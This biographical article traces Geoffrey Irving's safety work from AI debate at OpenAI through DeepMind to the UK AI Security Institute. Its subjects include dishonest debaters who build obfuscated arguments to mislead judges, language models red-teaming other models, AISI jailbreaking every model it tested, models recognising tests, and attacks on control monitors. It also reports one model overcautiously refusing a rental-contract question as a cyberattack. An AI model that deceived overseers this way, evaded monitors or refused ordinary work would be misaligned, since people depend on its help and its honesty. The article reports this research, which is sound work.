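# Geoffrey Irving's path from OpenAI to DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute, and his reasons for each move

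## OpenAI, 2017–2019: the debate proposal and the case for working with language

Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. He is the lead author of "AI safety via debate" (2018), a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Since then he has led safety research at DeepMind and served as chief scientist of a British government institute, and in June 2026 he co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution. He first worked in other fields. *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists a Stanford doctorate in computer science, work on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and Weta Digital, and screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E*, *Up* and *Tintin*. By his own count in *Why I joined AISI*, he had worked on AI and machine learning for ten years when he entered government in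 2024.

| Start | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI | Google Brain, a research group at Google | Co-led N2Formal, a project on proving theorems with neural networks |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Led the Reflection Team |
| 2019 | DeepMind | Led the Scalable Alignment Team |
| April 2024 (accepted December 2023) | UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), called the AI Security Institute since February 2025 | Chief scientist |
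| June 2026 | Resolution, at first called Sequent | Co-founder and chief scientist |

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Nobody can write down most human wishes as exact rules, so researchers train systems on human judgement instead. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs, a separate model learns to predict those ratings, and researchers train the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

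This works only as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI, compares the situation to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which leads to lazy and incorrect answers. Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided, usually with help from AI. Debate is one of these methods, and most of Irving's later work builds on it.

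### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and his OpenAI colleagues Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei start from the different kinds of help a human supervisor might need. Some tasks a person can simply demonstrate. Others, such as a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, a person can't demonstrate but can still judge by watching the robot try. With harder tasks, the supervisor may miss a flaw in the answer unless someone points it out, and that criticism may have a flaw that also needs pointing out, and so on. They proposed having two AI systems exchange such criticisms until a human has heard enough to decide.

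In the debate game, two systems see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The systems learn by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. To save human time, a model that predicts the judge's verdicts would settle most of the training games. After training, the system can answer without a debate, and the hope is that it has learned to give answers that would survive one.

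The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." "AI safety via debate" presents this as a claim to test, one that should hold in some settings and perhaps not in others. Where it holds, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth convincingly, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

Their main example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the systems, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick it. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge's opinion has changed twice by this point, which is why the debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say rather than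 when the judge feels sure. Alice also can't change her answer partway through. If she had replied to Bali with "no, Hawaii", she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Nobody in this exchange mentioned beaches, the price of flights or the time of year. The full case for Bali is a tree of every possible objection and reply, which is far too big to show anyone, so the judge sees only one path through it. That path is informative because the players chose it. Alice could have raised any objection, and she chose the passport because she expected it to be her strongest. If it fails, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too. In much the same way, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, without being able to evaluate the moves.

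The inference is only as good as the players. It also requires a rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. In ordinary competitive debating, debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered, so they try to cover the whole tree. The single-refutation rule works badly when a case consists of many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

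### How far a limited judge could see

To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, one that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). If a single system offers an answer with evidence *x*, and *H* checks it, the system can convince *H* of anything for which quickly checkable evidence exists. Problems of this kind form the class NP. Sudoku is a familiar example, because a completed grid is hard to produce but easy to check.

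Now add an opponent. Alice chooses *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and Alice's answer stands only if some *x* survives every possible *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is vastly larger. It includes the problem of playing perfectly in a turn-limited game of Go. The paper's theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer.

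One of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, shows how such a weak judge can settle such hard questions. In a scaled-down version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second figure is false (only 11 and 13 are prime), so Bob challenges it. She splits again, claiming two primes from 9 to 12. Bob challenges that, then her claim of one prime in 9 and 10, and she has to say that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check that the sums add up and that 9 is three times three. Getting down to one number takes four halvings from 16 and about forty from a trillion, and in both cases the judge tests only that one number at the end.

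Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because no trainable system will play perfectly in all of PSPACE and a person is not a reliable algorithm. The theorem does show that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck if the debaters are strong enough. The prime-number example assumed that Bob always knew which half was false, and that assumption caused problems in the later human experiments.

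The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and involved no language or people. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the full image. The honest one argued for the true digit and the liar for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, which then decided which of the two digits fitted better. The debaters could not fake a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. A search program picked their moves, trying 10,000 continuations for each.

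| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | With debate, liar free to change its story | With debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison is reasonably fair to the judge without debate, even though choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. In the committed version, a separate game was played for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. Commitment accounts for much of the gain. With four pixels, the honest side won only 59.7% of games when the liar could change its story during the game. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side could not refute an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

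These are real gains, but on a toy problem with evidence that nobody could forge. They don't show whether a human judge would behave as sensibly. One possible problem the paper lists is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already likes its conclusion.

### Why language, and why people

When Irving arrived at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already sketching alignment schemes that used reasoning in words to break problems down. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, Irving recalled that Christiano and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried RLHF on text in the summer of 2017, but it did not work. The 2018 debate paper used pixels instead of text partly because language models, systems trained to predict text, were still too weak to argue.

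Irving explained most clearly why he kept working with language in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He argued that an aligned system should do what people want, and that people explain what they want, and discover its complications, by talking. He, Christiano and Amodei had several safety algorithms that existed only as thought experiments and toy mathematics, and all of them involved talking problems through with a human. To learn where the algorithms failed, the three had to build them in language. Irving also argued that aligning a system for any task requires language plus whatever the task itself requires, so researchers have less to build if language is the task. The early work at OpenAI focused on summarising articles, which seemed self-contained because a judge could check the summary against the text.

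In 2018 Irving told Amodei that he would write a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The two already disagreed about how well good behaviour would carry over to stronger systems. Irving wrote the document in early 2019. His reasoning, as he described it to 80,000 Hours, was that internet text contains many good and bad ways of reasoning, that a language model learns them all, and that reinforcement learning can then select and strengthen the good ones. Irving and his colleagues had suspected that explicit step-by-step reasoning would be too slow to compete, until DeepMind's AlphaGo, the strongest Go player in the world, combined explicit search with learned intuition.

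The document was internal, so this account depends on Irving's memory seven years later. He says others at OpenAI thought the same way. Still, the direction was right, since reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learn by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Irving expected this sooner and says he was wrong about the timing.

If language was the route to very capable AI, then alignment methods had to work in language, with human judges, before such AI arrived. The AI systems of 2019 could not yet take part in a test of this, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, proposed using people as the debaters too. Two people argue, a third judges, and the experiment tests whether the winning strategy is honest. This requires no machine learning, but it does require people who know how to run careful experiments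 on human subjects, which most machine learning researchers do not. In the announcement on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell said the company was hiring full-time social scientists for this work.

Irving and Askell worried most about the judge. Debate should lead to better verdicts if the judge drops a prejudice once someone exposes it, but a judge who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed will train the debaters to flatter it. They guessed that debate improves the judgement of people above some threshold of ability and worsens it for those below. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, and they warned that the idea of a threshold was only an intuition.

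Their own trials were informal. In one game, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only one pixel from each player at the end. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. They distrusted the result because a judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. A human liar would struggle to do this, but an AI might not. They also staged expert debates in theoretical computer science before lay judges. In one, even the layperson who was present throughout picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions.

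### The physics debates and the obfuscated argument

To run such experiments properly, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, according to AXRP (2021). In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving were the main researchers on the project. They used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The judge, who did not know the answer, had at most ten minutes with the debate. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time and everyone involved to feel that the liar was at a basic disadvantage.

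Barnes and colleagues report that free-form debate fell far short of that, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on it. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak points. So the team imposed a structure. Each side broke its case into a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. This continued until the verdict depended on a narrow point.

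The liars then began exploiting ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air, and the liar used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that didn't know what came next. A liar had to commit to one meaning or risk a visible contradiction. An AI is easy to copy, but with human debaters the team had to improvise, for instance by backtracking and replaying the debate. Having to commit in advance had made the MNIST liars far weaker, and it seemed to help here too.

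The team then ran into a problem it could not fix. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about two water pipes, and was confident that without friction the jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to imply that one jet went farther. When arguing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

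In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can find, so the honest side cannot refute it. Their simplest example uses a huge number that a quick test shows to be composite (a product of smaller numbers), but whose factors nobody in the debate knows. The liar claims that it has no factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further does not help, because almost every small range really is free of factors, so the one the judge ends up checking will almost certainly support the liar's claim. The liar can also say that the honest side's proof contains an error that neither debater can locate, so the judge hears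 the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. In the physics arguments, the judge had no such clue. Their recipe for a dishonest debater is to pick a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that has about an even chance of being true if the dishonest debater's answer is wrong, argue from it, and repeat. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater has collected several plausible falsehoods from which the wrong answer follows. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. Spot checks offer little protection, because if one step in a thousand is false, a judge who examines ten at random will miss it 99 times in 100.

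An honest debater can object that the liar's whole argument is muddled. In Irving's retelling to 80,000 Hours, the liar replies that an opponent who knows there is a flaw should be able to point to it. That would be a fair demand of a perfect opponent, and the 2018 theorem assumed perfect opponents. Barnes and Christiano conclude that for debaters with limited computing power, the class of trustworthy answers shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which roughly covers arguments short enough to write out in full and check with some random sampling. Theorists suspect that MA is no bigger than NP, so in the worst case debate loses most of the power it gained from having an opponent.

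The experiments were small and mostly in-house, but this matters less than usual because one reliable way of cheating is enough to defeat a set of rules. The result is less certain to transfer to machines, which might find flaws that these debaters missed. Irving and others had raised the problem in theory some years earlier, and the experiments showed how easily people could produce such arguments in plain language. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he did not fully understand the problem until a couple of years before the interview.

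He also said there that it threatens every form of scalable oversight. In amplification, Christiano's method, a system answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. If the system cannot answer one of these correctly, the final answer can be wrong even though each visible step looks fine. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own outputs against a set of written principles, so it has to be able to produce the criticism that matters. Any of these methods can reward a false answer when a system is better at supporting it than at finding the evidence against it. Irving thinks failure is quite likely, though not certain, once AI passes the point where people can reliably supervise it. Later protocols fix part of the problem, but in 2026 he still said that there was no good solution.

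## DeepMind, 2019–2023: building the parts of debate with large language models

In April 2019 Irving gave a talk for OpenAI. His slides, *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), show his Reflection Team beside three other safety teams and list avoiding "adversarial races" among the company's policy aims. Later that year he moved to DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, to lead its Scalable Alignment Team. According to LawZero, the team worked on the safety of both AGI in general and large language models. Irving gives no reason for the move in his 2022 interview with AXRP, and no other public explanation from him has been found.

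DeepMind had no large language model when Irving arrived. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026), his critical history of alignment research, that the few people at DeepMind who took AGI seriously expected it to come from systems that learned by acting in simulated worlds. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thought language had limited value without "grounding", a connection between words and the real world.

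Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which credits Irving with swaying DeepMind toward large language models. Irving reproduced his OpenAI document on why language is enough. He argued that people are grounded, and that their writing already contains much of what they have learned from the world. He also knew, but could not say outright, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of its published GPT-2. He told his new colleagues that they needed to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae, another DeepMind researcher, started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model.

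### What had happened to debate

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, opened the July 2022 interview by asking what had become of debate. Irving said he was still building towards it. His team had tried parts of it, but a full system with long, multi-round debates did not exist, and most of the big uncertainties remained. He was fairly confident that future models would criticise themselves, but less confident about what the rules for doing so would be.

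Irving had changed his mind about the rule that kept the human judge silent until the end of a debate. He now thought it was obviously wrong, because judges need to ask what something means and to say what they currently believe, in case they have misunderstood. A judge in one of the OpenAI trials had made that kind of mistake. Irving expected that training would mostly lead debaters to consult the judge earlier, without a special rule. A debater who thinks she is winning has good reason to ask the judge before the end, because the verdict might otherwise surprise her. If the judge is confused, she can change her approach.

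Filan objected that human time is expensive and that debaters would ask for it constantly if there were no penalty for asking. He also said a debater who learns a lot about the judge might become better at manipulating them. Irving thought the benefits clearly outweighed the drawbacks, but he gave a substantive answer only to the objection about manipulation. He said he does not feel very safe if the only protection against a strong, malicious debater is its poor picture of the human. He wanted honesty to be the winning strategy even against a debater who knows the judge well. Nobody had shown that it would be, and the obfuscated arguments from the physics debates were a known way for honesty to fail to win.

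Irving also told AXRP that he was mostly leaving to others the problem that a model might ignore the debate game and deceive the people running it. In his own work, he assumed that somebody could get models to make a rough attempt at explaining themselves, and he tried to make the explaining as forgiving of human error as possible. Even a perfectly sincere model would still need debate or something like it, because it could not show a person its full reasons for a conclusion drawn from, say, 100 terabytes of text.

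### Answers with evidence attached

Every debate ends in claims that the judge has to check directly. If judges can check only what everybody already knows, debate can settle only a narrow range of questions. GopherCite, a system by Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues including Irving, widened that range by supplying evidence. As Irving described it to AXRP, the system takes a question, runs a Google search, reads a page, writes a short answer and copies a supporting passage word for word. People rate whether the answer is plausible and whether the passage supports it. RLHF then trains the system using a reward model that predicts these ratings.

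The project also moved away from the summarising tasks of the OpenAI years, which had turned out to need information from outside the article. A good summary explains jargon that the article doesn't, and in one dataset many summaries included currency conversions that the writers had looked up. People could ask GopherCite about anything, and Irving trusted safety research more if it worked under those conditions.

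Raters accepted 80% of the system's answers on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions, and 67% on part of ELI5, a set of questions that call for longer explanations. The team could also set the system to decline a question when the reward model scored its answer low. When it declined a third of the ELI5 questions, raters accepted 80% of the remaining answers. These figures imply that raters would have accepted only about 41% of the withheld answers, so for every hundred ELI5 questions, the system withheld about 14 acceptable answers and about 20 bad ones.

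The ratings measure approval rather than truth, since a real quotation can support a false answer. Irving thought this was quite rare but told AXRP that the team had no good estimate. Filan pointed out that the training seemed to reward finding convincing evidence for an answer the model had already given. Irving replied that one quotation was never supposed to be enough, and that later versions would use several and let an opponent respond with quotations of its own. Finding out whether a quotation was the model's real reason for its answer was a separate job for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Without an opponent, GopherCite presented only the evidence it had selected for its own answer, a limitation that debate was meant to address.

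Irving also found that writing good instructions for the people who rated the answers was itself a research problem, and that the instructions grew too long for anyone to memorise. He hoped that a system able to quote web pages could also quote the relevant instruction to a rater who needed reminding.

### Deciding when to ask a person

A system that declines questions needs to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Adam Gleave and Irving worked on this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, although their main aim was to reduce the need for human ratings by collecting them where they would most improve the reward model.

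That requires separating two kinds of uncertainty, which Irving explained to AXRP with a coin. Before the toss, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the chance of heads is even and no practical amount of study will improve the guess. After the coin has landed under a hand, the chance is still even for anyone who hasn't looked, but the uncertainty is now epistemic because there is a fact to discover. A rating that depends on the rater's mood that day is like the coin before the toss, so paying for it teaches the model little.

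The standard way to estimate uncertainty is ensembling, which means training several models and measuring how much they disagree. With large language models, this takes a great deal of computing and memory. DeepMind had only one copy of Chinchilla, the model that followed Gopher, and training its 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had taken months. Retraining only a fifth of them for each member of an ensemble would still produce 14 billion new parameters per member. Those would take up 28 gigabytes of memory, so ten members would need 280 gigabytes.

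Gleave's experiments were smaller than this, and the results were partly negative. The reward models' overall confidence was about right, but their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were only weakly related to their actual errors, so the method failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Irving suspected that one reason was that every member of the ensemble had started from the same language model, but he was not confident that this was the whole explanation.

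### Evenly matched opponents

Debate also needs systems that look for each other's mistakes. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues, with Irving as last author, used one language model to red-team another, which means attacking it on purpose to find its faults. The attacker wrote on the order of a million questions, the target answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts outputs into categories) flagged answers that seemed offensive or otherwise bad. The team then improved the attacker by training it on the questions that had drawn such answers, or by reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

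The classifier and the attacker could both be fairly crude. If the classifier rarely missed a bad answer, people could weed out its false alarms, and an attacker that usually failed was still useful because only its successes counted. Irving told AXRP that the target model's failures were not hard to find, and that researchers could aim the search at a particular problem, such as leaks of private information. He described the method, in which only the attacker learned, as a very primitive form of the self-play in debate.

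The team used Gopher to attack Gopher. A good attacker may need a lot of information about its target, and a model attacking itself has the same abilities as its target and, Irving hoped, some information about its own workings. The team had not compared this with using a different attacker. Irving also wanted a variety of models to attack one another eventually, which seems wise because two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same flaws.

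Irving gives a more general reason for matching opponents in *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, an undated essay on his website about Robert Caro's biography of the American president. Every senator was bound by the same rules, but Johnson knew them better, knew more about the other senators and moved faster. Irving argues that a large enough gap in skill has the same effect as rules that favour one player.

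His best example is a vote on the minimum wage. Senators were wandering on and off the floor during an hour reserved for discussion, and the count was against Johnson. As majority leader, he had a lot of control over when votes happened. When he noticed that the bill's strongest opponents all happened to be out of the room, he called the vote at once. The other senators were in effect relying on average attendance, while Johnson could choose the moment that suited him.

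Another episode is more directly relevant to debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the 1948 Senate race, Johnson claimed that organised labour controlled Coke Stevenson, a staunch conservative. The claim was so absurd that Stevenson did not think it worth a clear denial. A denial was easy to produce, but by the time he issued one, he lacked the money to spread it widely. Johnson kept repeating the lie, and the denial did not reach enough voters.

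Even so, *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson* ends optimistically. Johnson passed a large housing bill and raised the minimum wage, and Irving thinks the pursuit of power is enough to explain this, because a Southerner needed liberal support to become president. Designers of AI systems can also choose better rules. They can give agents equal resources and speed, let everyone see what each agent says so that contradictions are easier to spot, and ideally look inside the agents to see what they are thinking.

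Self-play makes it easy to match the debaters' skill, because both can be the same model. But equal skill doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find, and the human judge is still weaker than both. Johnson's case is also only partly reassuring, because he did good things while he needed other people's votes, and a far more capable AI might not need anyone's support.

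### Sparrow and the racist poems

Gopher could act as a polite chatbot if a prompt told it to be inclusive and avoid harmful language. It would then object to slurs, but Irving told AXRP that a user who tried a bit harder could trick it into misbehaving. Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF to behave better.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the team had extended Sparrow to poetry in about 2022. Until then, Sparrow had mostly answered factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist replies. After training on some poetry, it still answered factual questions acceptably, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems because what it had learned about avoiding racism in factual answers did not carry over to poetry.

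Irving gives this as one reason he distrusts generalisation, which he and Amodei had disagreed about at OpenAI. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that models were much weaker then, and that a more capable one would surely see the connection. Irving answered that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently treated a mundane question about his rental contract as a cyberattack and refused to help. He accepted that generalisation may improve as models do, but he did not think anyone should rely on it as heavily as the companies now do.

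The rental contract is weak support because the model in that case applied a safeguard too broadly, while Sparrow applied one too narrowly. The poems are better evidence, but they are still one anecdote about an old model. That failure was also easy to catch, since anyone can recognise a racist poem. Irving is more worried about AI doing work that people can no longer judge.

### Whether safety work speeds up AI

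A chatbot that follows instructions is also a better product. Filan suggested to Irving that his work was close to ordinary capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and might be making the problem worse. Irving mostly agreed that this was a relevant worry. Methods that turn a weak human signal into powerful behaviour improve AI, and he told AXRP it was fair to say that they risked bringing AGI sooner. But he thought alignment needs both models that sincerely try to explain themselves and procedures that can cope with human mistakes, and he saw no way to work on such procedures without some gain in capability. He chose this trade-off without estimating how large the risk or the benefit was.

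Some of his work was openly about capabilities, and he described Gopher that way. His publication list on ML Anthology, *Irving, Geoffrey*, also includes a 2022 paper on improving language models by letting them retrieve text from a collection of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). His role in Chinchilla, which was stronger than Gopher at a quarter of the size, is less clear, because he said "we made" it but may only have meant DeepMind.

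Ngo argues that research of this kind made the distinction between alignment and capabilities almost meaningless. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who described their work as alignment first made language models larger and then added RLHF, much as someone who cared only about capabilities would have done. They often reasoned that somebody else would do it anyway, but that person was most likely an alignment researcher at a rival company with the same excuse. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards methods such as debate, and Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. Sparrow helped prepare the way for Gemini, Google's later family of models. Hassabis, who had expected RLHF to fail, said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

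Ngo is not sure that faster progress has been bad for the world. He objects to people having great power if they tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend.

Ngo quotes Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF. Christiano believes that ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom in late 2022, would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers with a result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation. Beth Barnes cautions that OpenAI had trained the smaller model on the preferences of such raters, so the comparison probably favours it.

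Christiano also argues that holding back from RLHF creates what researchers call an overhang. People underestimate AI for longer, and progress is faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves almost nothing to slow progress down later. A commenter on the essay defends a narrower version, arguing that if a given level of capability arrives earlier, less computing power is available at that point, so AI moves more slowly through the most dangerous stretch. Whether earlier arrival is worthwhile depends on how much more useful a month of safety work is when researchers have near-dangerous models to study.

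Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, concedes in another comment on Ngo's essay that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. His better defence of RLHF is that researchers who tried debate without trying RLHF first could not tell whether an improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings. He adds that today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, so a fair assessment has to count the benefits of safety work too.

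Marks's point about comparison justifies much of Irving's work on GopherCite and Sparrow, but not his urging DeepMind to build large language models in the first place. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the push to scale up language models at OpenAI, while Irving supported it. Mallaby quotes Irving's recollection that when the models would not follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". DeepMind would probably have built such models anyway once OpenAI had shown what they could do, so Irving probably mainly affected when DeepMind built them.

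His arrival may also have helped safety at DeepMind. A commenter who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company coached researchers to dismiss existential risk from AI as science fiction, and names Irving among the people whose arrival helped change this. But by July 2022 DeepMind had the large models and still lacked the debate system Irving wanted them for. Irving later wrote that the arguments for accepting this kind of trade-off were correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

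## Joining the UK government, 2023–2026: slow progress on safety and the need for coordination

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) as a research director, and started there in April 2024. He gives both dates in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), a post on his website. Between the two jobs, he spent some of his time formalising interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

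The public record does not support some accounts that place Irving in the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. The Taskforce's second progress report (October 2023) names Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury as new recruits and does not mention Irving. The government turned the Taskforce into AISI in early November, before he had left DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who chaired both bodies, announced Irving's appointment on 5 February 2024 in *AI Safety Institute: third progress report*. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling the Taskforce in July 2023 that it might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

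Irving became chief scientist a few months after he started. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, dated 20 May 2024, lists him as a research director. The introduction to his essay *Why I joined AISI*, dated 3 October 2024 on AISI's blog, calls him chief scientist. The change came between those dates, unless AISI edited the introduction later.

### Why he left industry

Irving gave two main reasons in that essay. The first was that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. He expected many safety methods to work given enough time, but each still had to pass an important conceptual or experimental milestone before anyone could rely on it. He was counting only the problems that researchers already knew about, many of them for years. In debate, for example, Barnes and Christiano had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and nobody had found a good solution.

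Somebody had to buy time because the technical answers might come too late, and Irving doubted that AI companies could do this on their own. He thought most of their staff and leaders meant well but were under constant market pressure to put speed before caution. In September 2024 he told Billy Perrigo of *TIME* magazine that even companies wanting to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do". Governments could help the companies coordinate, and could make better decisions themselves if somebody told them plainly what the risks were and how much remained unknown.

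The second reason was that he thought he would be more useful there. All safety work was short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. According to Hogarth, when he arrived in June 2023 the responsible department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced systems), with three years' experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, because it could not match what companies paid. Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI, according to TIME (2024).

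Irving asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. This is weak evidence, since he doesn't say whom he asked, and a safety researcher's friends and colleagues probably share many of his worries. His own discomfort may have mattered more. In 2022 he had accepted that safety work at a company might also speed up AI, and he now called it a personal relief to do work he was confident was good overall. He ends the essay by inviting readers to apply for jobs at AISI, so it naturally presents the move in a good light, but he gave much the same reasons in his interview with Perrigo a month earlier.

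### What he did at AISI

AISI's technical staff were mostly running evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. While Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others were already handling evaluations. When someone asked for his own ideas, he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. In his first few days he advised on the wording of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and he attended the summit with the British delegation.

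By October 2024, Irving was spending most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. A case for an AI coding assistant might start from the claim that using it inside a particular company will not lead to a catastrophe. The writers break this claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and state their assumptions. A critic can then attack a specific step, much as a debater would.

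The argument that a model is safe has to change as models become more capable. For a weak model, the developer only has to show that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried, and can use capability tests to do so. For a stronger model, the developer may have to argue that monitoring and restrictions would prevent harm, an approach known as AI control. Once a model might be able to get past those defences, the developer has to show that it would not try to do harm, which requires evidence about its alignment.

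AISI set up a safety case team soon after Irving arrived and later split it into several, because its problems called for different kinds of work. When AISI began researching control, no company had control defences in place, so AISI's researchers invented some and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review what their models have done. At first, Irving spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases. By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest advising most of AISI's research teams.

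Even the argument for weak models has become harder to make, because it depends on tests, which newer models more often recognise. Irving discussed this with Nathan Labenz in March 2026 on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. One method he described takes coding sessions from AISI's engineers and changes a small detail to give the model an opportunity to misbehave in an otherwise real situation. He was not confident that such methods would keep working.

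By then AISI had tested about thirty models. Its testers had jailbroken every model whose safeguards they examined, getting it to give help it was supposed to refuse. But jailbreaks were taking longer to find in the areas companies defended most heavily, above all biological weapons. Irving thought the extra time still reduced harm, since it would deter some attackers and delay others. In the summer of 2025, AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for longer than a normal pre-release test would allow, and found a series of jailbreaks early enough for the companies to improve their defences.

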